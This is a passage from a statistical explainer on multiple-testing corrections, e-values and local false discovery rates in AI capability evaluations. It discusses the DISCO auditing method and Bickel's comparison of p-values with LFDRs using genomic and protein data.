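Conversely, suppose the evaluator adds 99 tests of things the model plainly can't do, such as physically lifting a crate. The Bonferroni correction then raises the p-value for the first capability from 0.0245 to 1, although the evaluator has learned nothing about that capability. Bickel observes that people often apply corrections because they believe few of the effects are real, but corrections that expressed only that belief would not depend on the number of tests. He recounts that in 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control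 Consortium similarly questioned correcting for the number of tests in genetics and instead used the proportion of variants linked to a disease as the prior probability.

Corrections are still useful for addressing selection. If an evaluator runs 100 tests and reports only the most striking result, readers need to know that the most extreme of 100 chance results would also look striking.

### Searches that invent their own hypotheses

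Selection is a greater problem when an AI auditor searches a model for unexpected behaviour. The auditor looks at some outputs, guesses a pattern, tries more prompts and revises the guess. Nobody knows beforehand how many hypotheses it will test, the hypotheses overlap, and the auditor may run more queries on whichever look promising. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits this kind of search badly because it needs a fixed list of hypotheses and limited dependence between tests.

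*E-values* can avoid these problems. In one example, an evaluator bets against the claim that a model succeeds at most 10% of the time, starting with a stake of 1. Each success triples the stake, and each failure multiplies it by 7/9. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet breaks even on average. At lower rates, it loses on average. After 50 attempts, the stake is about 2.5 if the model succeeded 10 times and about 2,170 if it succeeded 15 times.

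An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Under the null, it reaches 20 at most one time in 20, so rejecting the null when the e-value is 20 or more is a valid test at the 5% level. This guarantee holds whenever the evaluator chooses to stop betting. Evaluators can also multiply successive e-values, provided each bet is fair given the earlier results, so a weak first result still counts when someone runs a second test.

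Wang and Ramdas introduced *eBH*, the version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(0.05 × k), and flags everything down to that rank. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. If it raises R flags, each flagged e-value E is at least m/(0.05 × R), so 1/R is at most 0.05 × E/m. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false share, so that share is at most the sum of 0.05 × E/m over the absent capabilities. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the e-values are dependent. The false share therefore averages at most 5% times the share of capabilities that are absent.

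In exchange for this robustness, eBH is less powerful. Of the eight capabilities in the table, the five with the most successes get e-values of about 2,170, 146, 38, 9.8 and 2.5 under the betting scheme. The first three cutoffs are 160, 80 and 53, so eBH flags only two capabilities, while Benjamini–Hochberg flagged five. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes more generally that eBH's false discovery rate is often far below the target, which reduces its power. Wang and Ramdas accept that p-values are usually more powerful when their assumptions hold. So an evaluator with a fixed battery of independent tests has little reason to switch to eBH.

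### DISCO and its experiments

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested these tools on searches run by language models. They set five harmless tasks. In one, the auditor had to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The other four concerned cautious wording, the colour of cats in generated images, whether people in images are right-handed, and whether a model can complete a symmetrical pattern. The auditors included Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with budgets of 400 to 900 queries.

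The researchers compared five ways of searching without statistical tests, ranging from asking the model to describe itself to an "investigator agent" that kept a research log. They then checked each reported pattern with fresh queries, 100 by default. To estimate the false share, they used the fact that half of all false patterns should have a p-value above 0.5 in this check, so doubling the proportion above 0.5 gives an estimate of the total. (They counted a pattern as verified if its new p-value was at most 0.05.)

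The 0.4 to 0.95 range for uncorrected searches is a range of averages over the tasks, and single results varied more. The estimated false share was 0.08 when Claude searched for recipe patterns using adaptively chosen edge cases, and 1.00 when a fixed set of probes was used to search for patterns in handedness. According to one false report, an image model fell below 90% accuracy on dense or fragmented patterns, but it completed 99 of 100 new ones correctly. A true report concerned vertically stacked characters, where the model got only 70 of 100 right.

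To add eBH to a search, the researchers used half the queries for the search and the other half to test what it found. They converted each p-value into an e-value with the formula κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. At a target of 0.1, the estimated false discovery rate fell to 0.02 or less on average in the text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 in the image tasks. The researchers suggest that the rates above 0.1 may come from hypotheses too poorly worded to verify. On average, the searches lost 36% of their true discoveries.

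Part of this loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, an auditor could test up to 30 hypotheses, so eBH must use m = 30. If the auditor gives each hypothesis three batches, it tests only ten, and every cutoff is three times as high as it would be with m = 10. Using the actual number instead is not safe, because the proof of eBH requires m to be fixed. An auditor that sees strong results may explore fewer new ideas, which would make the number of hypotheses depend on the e-values.

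Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, weakens that tie. In each round the auditor picks an earlier hypothesis or invents a new one, and a separate model call writes fresh queries for it. The system runs a test whose form it fixed before seeing any data, converts the p-value to an e-value, and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result. When choosing what to test next, the auditor sees only a rough category for each running e-value, such as weak or moderate evidence, and none of the model's answers. The system closes a hypothesis once its running e-value reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. At the end, the system applies eBH using the number of hypotheses actually tested.

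The guarantee then combines the usual eBH limit, slightly adjusted, with an allowance for the chance that some false hypothesis reaches 50 by luck. In the experiments, this allowance averaged about 0.04 for text and 0.02 for images.

The next table gives averages per run. "Fixed-limit eBH" searches much like DISCO but sets the number of hypotheses in advance. The "simple cutoff" flags any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, which limits the error rate of each test but not the false discovery rate.

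| Method | Verified patterns, text | Estimated false share, text | Verified patterns, images | Estimated false share, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, uncorrected | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Fixed-limit eBH | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Simple cutoff | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more real patterns than even the uncorrected investigator, so it more than made up for the power lost to eBH. In the symmetry task, however, it verified about one pattern per run, no better than fixed-limit eBH and slightly worse than the investigator with eBH. The table averages over two versions of DISCO, one of which let the auditor see exact e-values and model outputs. In the text tasks, the restricted version, which lacked this access, did better, with 8.9 verified patterns against 5.3.

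The last row weakens the case for false discovery rate control, since the simple cutoff did about as well without such a guarantee. In a simulation with rare patterns, though, the same rule exceeded its target. Both can happen because the share of flags that are false depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. A cutoff of 10 lets through up to 10% of false hypotheses. If half the hypotheses are true and the test catches nearly all of them, at most about 9% of the flags are false, but if only one in 50 is true, the share can reach 83%. The auditors in the language-model tasks evidently proposed many true hypotheses. An auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour might not, and the guarantee would then matter more than the table suggests.

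### What the guarantee leaves open

A false discovery rate of 5% means that the share of flags that are false averages 5% over repeated batteries, counting a battery with no flags as zero. Suppose every capability in a battery is absent. Benjamini–Hochberg will raise no flags at least 95% of the time, and when it does raise flags, all of them will be false. The false discovery rate is still at most 5%, but a reader who receives one of those lists and assumes that 95% of it is real will be wrong about every entry.

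The average also hides differences within a list. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, simulated 64 tests with three quarters of the null hypotheses true. With Benjamini–Hochberg at 20%, the weakest discovery was more likely false than true. Even at 5%, they found settings in which it was false more than 30% of the time. The strong results kept the average low enough for weak ones to be included. The q-value, which many programs print beside each result, has the same limitation because it also describes a list rather than a single result.

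Soloff and colleagues propose a procedure that controls the probability that the last flag on the list is false. It subtracts 0.05 × k/m from the kth smallest p-value and flags every capability up to the rank where the difference is lowest. In the battery of eight, the differences for the first five ranks are −0.0062, −0.0115, −0.0155, −0.0156 and −0.0067. The lowest is at rank four, so the procedure does not flag the capability with 10 successes, which Benjamini–Hochberg flagged. If the p-values of absent capabilities are evenly spread and the results are independent, the probability that the last flag is false is 5% times the share of capabilities that are absent. Counts from 50 attempts meet the first condition only roughly, and in the simulations correlated results raised the probability above this level.

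This is again an average over batteries. In this battery, the last capability flagged had 11 successes, which is 9.8 times as likely at a success rate of 30% as at 10%. The chance that this capability is absent is 9% if half the capabilities in the battery are present, and 48% if only a tenth are.

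## Estimating the local false discovery rate of each flag

The 9% and 48% chances that a capability with 11 successes is absent are local false discovery rates. Both come from applying Bayes's theorem to the *two-groups model*, which treats the battery's results as a mixture of results from absent and present capabilities.

### The formula

Let f0(x) be the probability that an absent capability scores x successes, and f1(x) the probability that a present one does. A capability picked at random from the battery is absent and scores x with probability π0 × f0(x). It is present and scores x with probability π1 × f1(x). There is no other way to get a score of x, so the chance that a capability with that score is absent is

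LFDR(x) = π0 × f0(x) / (π0 × f0(x) + π1 × f1(x))

The binomial formula gives f0 and f1 once the evaluator has chosen the success rates for "absent" and "present". At rates of 10% and 30%, the probability of exactly 10 successes in 50 attempts is 1.52% if the capability is absent and 3.86% if it is present. The evaluator also has to estimate or assume π0, which is a property of the whole battery.

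The p-value ignores how a present capability would score, while the LFDR compares the two explanations at the score the model actually got. The comparison is easiest to follow in odds:

odds of absence = (π0 / π1) × (f0(x) / f1(x))

Ten successes are about 2.5 times as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent, so they divide the odds of absence by about 2.5. If 90% of the capabilities in the battery are absent, the odds of absence fall from 9 to about 3.5, which is a probability of 78%. Each further success in place of a failure divides the odds by another 3.9.

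| Successes | p-value | LFDR if 90% are absent | LFDR if 50% are absent | LFDR if 10% are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.058 | 93% | 60% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.0245 | 78% | 28% | 4% |
| 11 | 0.0094 | 48% | 9% | 1% |
| 12 | 0.0032 | 19% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 0.0010 | 6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.00007 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

A capability with nine successes is not flagged, so an evaluator who lists only the flags would leave it out. Nine successes are slightly more likely when a capability is absent than when it is present. But if 90% of the capabilities in the battery are present, this result lowers the chance that the capability is present only from 90% to 86%.

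### How much depends on the two success rates

The rate for "present" is a guess about capabilities nobody has yet confirmed, and the LFDR is sensitive to it. If the rate is 20% instead of 30%, ten successes in 50 favour presence by a factor of 9.2, and the LFDR in a battery where 90% of capabilities are absent falls from 78% to 49%. This is the lowest LFDR that any rate for "present" could give, because 20% is the success rate the model showed. If the evaluator had assumed 50%, the LFDR would exceed 99.9%, since ten successes in 50 are far more likely at a rate of 10% than at 50%. An evaluator who sets the rate for "present" too high will therefore dismiss moderate abilities as absent.

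The rate for "absent" matters as much. A p-value calculated at 10% is safe for any lower rate, because lower rates make high scores rarer still. For the LFDR, the same choice can greatly overstate the chance of absence. If absent capabilities really succeed only 5% of the time, ten successes in the same battery give an LFDR of 3%. If half of them succeed 5% of the time and half 10%, it is 64%. (A lenient grader would push the rate up instead, which is one reason to estimate f0 from data.)

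A more general solution is to allow many possible rates. *Multiple Testing Of Composite Null Hypotheses With High Dimensional Count Data* (Asare, Rudra and Habiger, 2026) does this for counts of bacteria and of molecules in meat. It gives each of several effect sizes a weight, estimates the weights from all the data together, and defines the LFDR as the total probability of the negligible effect sizes. In a battery, the evaluator would calculate a flag's LFDR by adding up the probabilities of all success rates of 10% or less.

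Asare and colleagues developed the method because, in the bacteria data, tests against an effect of exactly zero picked out abundant species with negligible effects and missed larger effects in rare ones. The same could happen in a battery where some capabilities get far more attempts than others. With 10,000 attempts, a test against a success rate of 10% would flag a true rate of 11% about 95% of the time, though few readers would care about the difference.

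### From single flags to the whole list

Each flag is real with probability 1 − LFDR, so the expected number of real flags is the sum of these probabilities. The average LFDR is the expected fraction of flags that are false. Neither calculation requires the capabilities to be independent, because expected values add even when the capabilities are dependent.

Benjamini–Hochberg flagged five of the eight capabilities in the battery used earlier to compare corrections, with 15, 13, 12, 11 and 10 successes. If half of such capabilities are absent, the five LFDRs add up to 0.41, so we expect about 4.6 of the flags to be real and 8% to be false. If 90% are absent, we expect 3.5 to be real and 30% to be false. If 10% are absent, we expect 4.9 to be real and 1% to be false. The probability that every flag is real also depends on whether the capabilities are independent. If they are, and half of such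 capabilities are absent, it is 63%.

The same sum over the unflagged capabilities estimates how many real ones the evaluator missed. The three unflagged capabilities in this battery had 9, 6 and 4 successes. If half of all the capabilities are absent, the expected number missed is 0.4, and if 10% are absent, it is about 1. In the prostate cancer data, Efron estimated that 7% of the 6,033 genes, or about 422, differed between patients and healthy men, but only 51 had an LFDR of 20% or less. The study had too little power to identify the rest, and he expected a repeat to list about 50 genes, with very little overlap with the first list.

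An evaluator can also use this average to choose which results to flag. *Empirical Bayes cumulative ℓ-value multiple testing procedure for sparse sequences* (Abraham, Castillo and Roquain, 2021) studies a procedure that ranks results by LFDR and flags as many as possible while keeping their average LFDR below a target. With a target of 5%, it would flag two capabilities in the battery of eight if 90% are absent, four if half are, and six if 10% are. The sixth is the one with nine successes, which no correction based on p-values flagged. Abraham and colleagues prove that the procedure's false discovery rate approaches the target when real effects are strong and rare among a very large number of tests, but a battery of eight is far from meeting those conditions.

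### Why the q-value is usually lower

A result's q-value is lower than the probability that this particular result is false, because it also averages over all the stronger results. Readers easily confuse the two. In the battery with 90 of 100 capabilities absent, a score of 10 would have a q-value of about 19% but an LFDR of 78%.

*Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) reports that the 25 genes at one extreme of the prostate data had an average LFDR of about 0.105, which was also the q-value of the weakest of them. But their individual LFDRs ranged from 0.01 for a strong result to 0.20 for the weakest.

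Bickel (2016), in *Correcting false discovery rates for their bias toward false positives*, compares selecting a gene by its q-value to choosing a job candidate for an interview by averaging their test score with those of all the better applicants. His correction multiplies the estimated false discovery rate for the result at rank i by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i. This factor comes from assuming that the LFDRs of the listed results follow an exponential distribution, the least informative choice when only their average is known. In data on 6,103 tomato genes, 545 had an estimated rate of 0.2 or less before the correction, and 69 did after it.

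Bickel applied the same reasoning to a trial of drugs that dissolve blood clots. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% rejected four of 15 null hypotheses. If the average LFDR of those four is 5%, he would expect the individual values to be about 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The highest would then be about twice the 5% that a reader might assume for each.

Soloff and colleagues add an economic argument. An investigator can always leave out the weakest flag, so each flag must be worth the cost of following it up, however good the list is on average.

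*Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (Mostow and Xiang, 2026) describes how weak results become "free riders" on strong ones. An evaluator could exploit this, even unintentionally. When the battery of eight also contained 12 capabilities with no sign of success, Benjamini–Hochberg dropped the capability with 10 successes. If the evaluator then added ten tests of things the model obviously can do, such as correcting spelling, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag that capability again. The LFDR avoids this problem only if the evaluator excludes the easy tests when estimating the base rate.

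The q-value can exceed the LFDR when most capabilities are present, because the usual version sets π0 to 1, which overstates the share of flags that are false. In a battery where 90% of the capabilities are present, a capability with 15 successes has a q-value of about 0.015% and an LFDR of 0.005%. Both are negligible, so this exception matters little in practice.

### Estimating the parts from the results

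With thousands of tests, an evaluator needs no assumption about f1, because the denominator of the LFDR formula is the overall frequency of a score, which can be estimated from the data. Efron counted 17 genes in one narrow range of the prostate results, where he expected 2.68 from genes with no real difference, so the estimated LFDR there was 2.68/17, or 16%. A smooth curve through all the counts gave 24%. His software, locfdr, fits such a curve automatically.

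Setting π0 to 1 turns this estimate into an upper limit, so the LFDR at a given p-value is at most 1 divided by the density of p-values there. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) states this limit for p-values that are evenly spread when the null hypothesis is true. If p-values near 0.01 are four times as common as an even spread would produce, at most a quarter of the results there should be false positives.

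A battery of 100 evaluations is too small to estimate each flag's local false discovery rate reliably. If all the capabilities were absent, about 1.5 would score exactly 10. The upper limit on the rate for that score is 38% if four actually score 10 and 76% if two do, so one or two chance results could double or halve the estimate. Efron says local calculations need at least hundreds of tests.

Even with enough tests, the choice of software matters. Landy and Parmigiani (2024), in *fdrSAFE*, compared three popular packages on simulated data and found that they often disagreed and none was consistently best. Their method simulates data sets that resemble the real one, tries 292 combinations of packages and settings on them, and averages the ten that do best. It assumes that test statistics vary continuously around zero, but success counts do not.

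For dozens or hundreds of tests, an evaluator can make up for scarce data with a stronger assumption, that all present capabilities have the same success rate. The evaluator then looks for the values of π0 and that rate that make the results of the whole battery most likely. This is *maximum likelihood* with one alternative, and it maximises

likelihood = product over all capabilities of (π0 × f0(x) + π1 × f1(x))

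Padilla and Bickel (2010), in *Empirical Bayes methods corrected for small numbers of tests*, point out that this method uses each result twice, first to estimate the parameters and then to estimate that result's own LFDR. A high score therefore lowers its own LFDR, because including it in the first step makes high scores look more typical of capabilities that are present. Their best correction leaves out each result when estimating the parameters used to judge it.

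*Simple estimators of false discovery rates* (2011) proposes another estimator, which makes weaker assumptions and is meant for as few as two hypotheses. It estimates each result's local false discovery rate as the q-value of the result ranked twice as far down the list, or as 100% if the list is too short.

With only the eight tests in this battery, these methods can give very different estimates. All the estimates in the table are for the capability with 10 successes, which ranks fifth.

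| Method | Estimate | What it assumes about present capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| q-value, with π0 set to 1 | 4% | nothing |
| Bickel's correction of the q-value | 9% | nothing about success rates |
| Doubling the rank | 100% | nothing about success rates |
| Maximum likelihood, rate fixed at 30% | 16% | all succeed 30% of the time |
| Maximum likelihood, rate estimated | 3% | all share one unknown rate |
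| The same, leaving this capability out | 4% | all share one unknown rate |

With the rate fixed at 30%, the most likely share of absent capabilities is 33%. The eight results are about 160 times as likely with that share as with 90%, so they count against some base rates, but a wide range in between fits almost as well as 33%. With the rate left free, the best fit is a rate of about 22% with 20% of capabilities absent, which makes 10 successes look typical of a present capability.

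Padilla and Bickel had the same difficulty with the 20 blood proteins. Among proteins with estimated LFDRs between 0 and 20%, which ones appeared to be affected by cancer depended on the method. They then simulated studies of 3 and 15 proteins with known answers. When at least 90% of 15 proteins were unaffected, ordinary maximum likelihood understated the LFDR by a median of 17 percentage points across the settings, and leaving out the protein in question did not help. Doubling the rank understated it by 9 points. But when many proteins were affected, doubling the rank overstated the LFDR by as much as 55 points with 15 proteins, while corrected maximum likelihood was close to the true value.

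Padilla and Bickel acknowledge that these errors are probably larger in practice, because their simulated data were independent and fitted the model that maximum likelihood assumes. When the share affected is unknown, they recommend a weighted combination of maximum likelihood and a conservative estimator. This limits the worst errors in both directions, but an evaluator with a small battery would gain more from evidence about the base rate from outside the battery.

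### An LFDR without random capabilities

The two-groups model treats the presence of each capability as random. Many statisticians object because an AI model either can or cannot do a task. On a strict frequentist view, the probability that a particular capability is absent is therefore 0 or 1, and the evaluator doesn't know which.

*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) avoids the objection by redefining the LFDR. It treats which hypotheses are true as fixed and only the test results as random. The LFDR at a score is then the expected number of absent capabilities with that score, divided by the expected number of all capabilities with that score. The formula gives the same numbers as before. In a battery where 90% of the capabilities are absent, the LFDR for 10 successes is still 78%, but it now describes the group of capabilities with that score.

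The definition adds up each capability's own probabilities, so the capabilities that are present don't all need to have the same success rate. The results don't need to be independent either, although the LFDR is harder to estimate when they are strongly related.

Xiang and colleagues prove three properties for test statistics that vary continuously. First, if some hypothesis in the set has a statistic of exactly t, the LFDR at t is the probability that its null hypothesis is true. The random element is which hypothesis produced the statistic.

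Second, the LFDR is calibrated, meaning that a quarter of results with an LFDR of 25% are false. Any other calibrated forecast based on the test statistic alone is an average of LFDRs, so it can't separate true results from false ones any more finely. Third, for any fixed weighting of false flags against misses, flagging results below a certain LFDR minimizes the expected weighted number of errors among rules that judge each result by its own statistic.

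Calibration was checked in 10,000 simulations of 3,000 tests each, with the null hypothesis true in 95% of the tests. About a quarter of the results with an estimated LFDR near 25% were false positives, compared with about half of those with a q-value near 25%.

Success counts complicate the first property because several capabilities can have the same score. If an evaluator picks one of the tied capabilities at random, the chance that it is absent can differ from the LFDR. The LFDR still exactly equals the ratio of expected numbers, so over many batteries it gives the right share of absent capabilities among all those that scored 10. Repeating the batteries could test a developer's report that "78% of capabilities with this score are absent", if the base rate and success rates were right.

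The frequentist LFDR also does not account for what the evaluator knows about a particular capability. Xiang and colleagues suggest using a smaller reference class in that case. Efron's formula for a hypothesis with its own prior probability replaces the battery's prior odds of absence, π0/π1, with the odds for that capability. Suppose that 90% of the capabilities in a battery are absent, but that before the test experts gave one capability an even chance of being present because the previous model had nearly acquired it. After ten successes, that capability would have a 28% chance of being absent, compared with 78% for a capability with the same score and no such history.

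## Which number is closer when most capabilities are absent, and when most are present

For ten successes in 50 attempts, the p-value is 2.45%, while the local false discovery rate (LFDR) ranges from 4% to 78% depending on the base rate. An LFDR based on a badly wrong base rate can be further from the truth than the p-value.

Bickel compares the two numbers by their distance from the truth value of the null hypothesis, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If the capability is absent, the null hypothesis is true, so a report of 2.45% is off by 0.98 and a report of 78% by 0.22. If the capability is present, the errors are 0.02 and 0.78. Bickel squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, and "average error" below refers to the result. Someone who reports 50% for everything has an average error of 0.5.

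Scoring by squared error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. *Estimating the Truth Indicator Function of a Statistical Hypothesis* (Hwang and Pemantle, 1997) explains this with a weather forecaster who receives a penalty after each forecast. Under a "proper" penalty, such as squared error, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30% does best by forecasting 30%. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the same forecaster would do best by forecasting 0%.

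### Twenty blood proteins

Bickel's real data are the levels of 20 proteins in the blood of 55 women with HER2-positive breast cancer, 35 women whose tumours mostly had hormone receptors (the ER/PR group) and 64 healthy women. For each protein and each cancer group, the null hypothesis is that the average level is the same as in healthy women.

He first analysed all 20 proteins together, using maximum likelihood and assuming that every affected protein has an effect of the same size. The estimated share of unaffected proteins (π0) was 22% in the HER2 group and 89% in the ER/PR group. He then analysed each protein as if nobody had measured the other 19, calculating a p-value and two LFDRs, one with π0 restricted to at least 50% and one with π0 restricted to at least 90%. The restriction is necessary because maximum likelihood applied to a single result almost always sets π0 to the lowest value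 allowed, which would otherwise be zero. The chosen minimum therefore acts as an assumed base rate.

In the HER2 group, the single-protein p-values closely matched the LFDRs from the joint analysis. In the ER/PR group, the single-protein LFDRs were much closer to the joint-analysis LFDRs than the p-values were.

The match in the first group follows mostly from arithmetic. The table gives the LFDR for results at various distances from zero, assuming for illustration that real effects average two standard errors.

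| Distance from zero, in standard errors | Two-sided p-value | LFDR if 22% of nulls are true | LFDR if 89% of nulls are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 97% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 17% | 86% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 69% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 3% | 45% |

The p-value happens to approximate the LFDR well over most of this range when 22% of the null hypotheses are true, but it is far too low when 89% are true. For a result two standard errors from zero, the single-protein LFDR is 71% with a floor of 90%, close to the 69% in the last column, and 21% with a floor of 50%.

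This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows which proteins cancer affects. Bickel compared the single-protein numbers with a joint estimate from only 20 results, and Padilla and Bickel's simulations showed how inaccurate such estimates can be with 15 proteins. The joint estimate also comes from the same kind of model as the single-protein LFDRs. The protein data show when the two methods agree, but judging which is more accurate requires a comparison with known answers.

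### Simulations with known answers

Bickel therefore simulated test statistics from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. He drew 100 values with a mean of 0 for true null hypotheses, 100 with a mean of 2 for weaker real effects, and 100 with a mean of 4 for stronger ones. He calculated each method's error separately for true and false null hypotheses, then weighted the two errors to represent any base rate.

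The LFDRs were much more accurate when at most 10% of the null hypotheses were false, even with a lower bound far from the true π0. Bickel reports that the p-value was closer to the truth when at least 50% were false, which he concludes "largely vindicates" confidence levels when an investigator knows nothing about the base rate.

Random error isn't the main concern, even with only 100 draws, which estimate the p-value's mean squared error under a true null hypothesis (1/3) to within about 0.03. The expected errors can also be calculated without simulation. For an effect of 2 and a floor of 90%, when 10% of the null hypotheses are false, the average error is about 0.55 for the p-value and 0.26 for the LFDR. When 90% are false, it is about 0.31 for the p-value and 0.64 for the LFDR. The p-value becomes closer than the LFDR once about 45% are false, which fits Bickel's boundary of 50%.

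For an effect of 4, the same calculation does not support that boundary, because the p-value becomes more accurate than the LFDR only when about 89% of the null hypotheses are false. Strong effects usually produce results so extreme that even a badly wrong base rate hardly changes the LFDR, but the p-value is still as inaccurate as before whenever the null hypothesis is true. The boundary therefore depends on both the strength of the tests and the base rate.

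### Why the base rate matters so much

Consider all capabilities with the same score, and let L be the share of them that are absent. If the evaluator reports the number q for each of them, the expected squared error is

L × (1 − q)² + (1 − L) × q² = L × (1 − L) + (q − L)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because we can't tell from the score which of these capabilities are absent. The second is zero only if q equals L, the LFDR. So no other report based on the score can have a lower expected error than an LFDR with the correct base rate and success rates. Bickel adds that under any bounded measure of loss, decisions based on the true LFDR are at least as good on average as any others, even for a single test, if the hypothesis is drawn at random from the population that the base rate describes.

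The p-value can therefore be more accurate than the LFDR only when the LFDR contains an error. In Bickel's simulations, the errors were that the estimate of π0 was usually the floor and that the size of the real effect came from the single result being judged.

The p-value has a large mean squared error when most capabilities are absent. If the null hypothesis is true and the test statistic is continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its mean squared error is the average of (1 − p)², which is 1/3. Over a battery, its mean squared error is therefore at least π0/3, however powerful the tests are.

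Now suppose the evaluator runs no tests and reports the known π0 for every capability. The mean squared error is

π0 × (1 − π0)² + π1 × π0² = π0 × π1

This is less than π0/3 whenever π1 is below one third. An evaluator who knows that fewer than a third of the capabilities are present would do better to ignore the test results and quote the base rate than to report p-values. For counts from 50 attempts, the threshold is about 27% instead of a third, because the p-values of absent capabilities are somewhat higher than if they were evenly spread.

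In Bickel's extreme example, at most 100 of a million populations have a real effect. The single measurement is about 7.4 times as likely if the effect is real, but multiplying prior odds of 1 in 10,000 by 7.4 still gives a probability below 0.08%. The null hypothesis has a probability of 99.93% if 100 populations have a real effect and 99.999% if only one does, so an investigator here could be wrong about the base rate by a factor of 100 and still reach the same conclusion.

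The genomic assumption is unlikely to be as safe for an AI battery. Suppose an evaluator assumes that 90% of capabilities are absent when only 10% are. Ten successes in 50 attempts then get an LFDR of 78%, so the evaluator would report that the capability is probably absent. The correct LFDR is 4%, which means that 96% of capabilities with that score are present. The p-value of 2.45% is much closer to the correct figure.

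### Intervals for the size of an effect

A wrong base rate causes similar errors in interval estimates. A 95% confidence interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, whatever the base rate. An LFDR-based interval comes from a distribution that assigns a probability equal to the LFDR to "no effect" and spreads the rest over other values. Bickel tested both kinds of interval with 800 draws from the null distribution and 800 from the alternative. The LFDR-based intervals had poor coverage when most null hypotheses were false.

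When the LFDR is at least 97.5%, the 95% interval shrinks to the single value zero. If every interval does this, the share that contain the truth equals the share of null hypotheses that are true, so coverage is excellent when 99% of the nulls are true but useless when only 10% are.

Suppose a capability has 8 successes in 50 attempts. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 29%. If the evaluator assumes that 90% of capabilities are absent, the LFDR is 98%, and the LFDR-based interval contains only the success rate of an absent capability. If 90% are actually present, that interval contains the true rate for only 39% of capabilities with this score.

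In exchange, the intervals are much narrower when the base rate is right, which Bickel considers their main advantage. *Large-scale interval and point estimates from an empirical Bayes extension* (Bickel, 2010) combines the two approaches by using the LFDR as the probability of no effect and spreading the rest according to the confidence distribution. In Bickel's simulations, these intervals contained the true value more often than their stated level. But he designed the method for data on thousands of genes. For a single test, *Empirical Bayes and fiducial effect-size estimation for small numbers of tests* (Padilla and Bickel, 2015) reports better intervals than the ordinary confidence interval, using a fiducial probability of the null hypothesis that comes from the data without a prior. Methods in the confidence tradition are therefore still the safer choice for intervals when an evaluator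 is testing one capability and has no idea of the base rate.

### The case against reading p-values as probabilities

Bickel's comparison treats the p-value as if it were a probability that the null hypothesis is true. Many statisticians regard this as a mistake, and their objection is much older than the LFDR.

Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis has a 95% probability of being true, even if its prior probability was quite small. According to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (2022), the same result was central to Harold Jeffreys's work in the late 1930s. The conflict arises in large samples because a p-value of 5% always means a result about two standard errors from the null value, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. A barely significant result in a huge sample is therefore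 a tiny effect, and if real effects are usually larger, the null hypothesis explains it better.

An evaluation with many attempts can have the same problem. If a model succeeds 1,060 times in 10,000 attempts, the p-value against a 10% success rate is about 2.4%, almost the same as for 10 successes in 50. But a model with a 30% success rate would succeed about 3,000 times. The result is therefore overwhelming evidence that the capability is absent, unless "present" includes success rates barely above 10%.

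In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) argued that p-values mislead in small samples too. They gave the null hypothesis a prior probability of one half and looked for the distribution of real effects that would make the null's posterior probability as low as possible. The table gives the results for a two-sided p-value of 5%.

| Allowed distributions of real effects | Lowest probability of the null hypothesis |
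|---|---|
| Any distribution | 13% |
| Any that is symmetric around the null value | 23% |
| Symmetric, with larger effects never more likely than smaller ones | 29% |
| Normal, centred on the null value | 32% |

Even the most favourable distribution gives the null hypothesis a probability more than twice the p-value. With a symmetric distribution, an investigator would have to start with a prior probability of only 15% for the null hypothesis to reach a posterior probability of 5%.

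They also give the example of an astronomer who looks through old records of tests in which half of the null hypotheses eventually proved true, and picks out the results between 1.96 and 2 standard errors from zero. The null hypothesis was true in at least 22% of these.

Berger and Sellke attribute the discrepancy to the way a p-value lumps a borderline result with much stronger ones. They compare this to a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 when the true weight is higher. If heavy weights count against the null hypothesis, a stuck reading of 100 is stronger evidence against it than a genuine reading of 100, and calculating a p-value amounts to treating every reading as stuck.

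Bickel agrees that a p-value can be far from the actual error rate, which depends on the base rate whether or not anyone knows it, but he denies that Bayesian probabilities must therefore be better. When information is scarce, a Bayesian probability based on a guessed prior can also be far from the one that the true base rate would give. An investigator wants to know whether the null hypothesis is true, so the fair test is which number comes closer to the answer. Bickel also argues that he is not misreading the p-value, because in his setting it is a legitimate confidence level for the null hypothesis.

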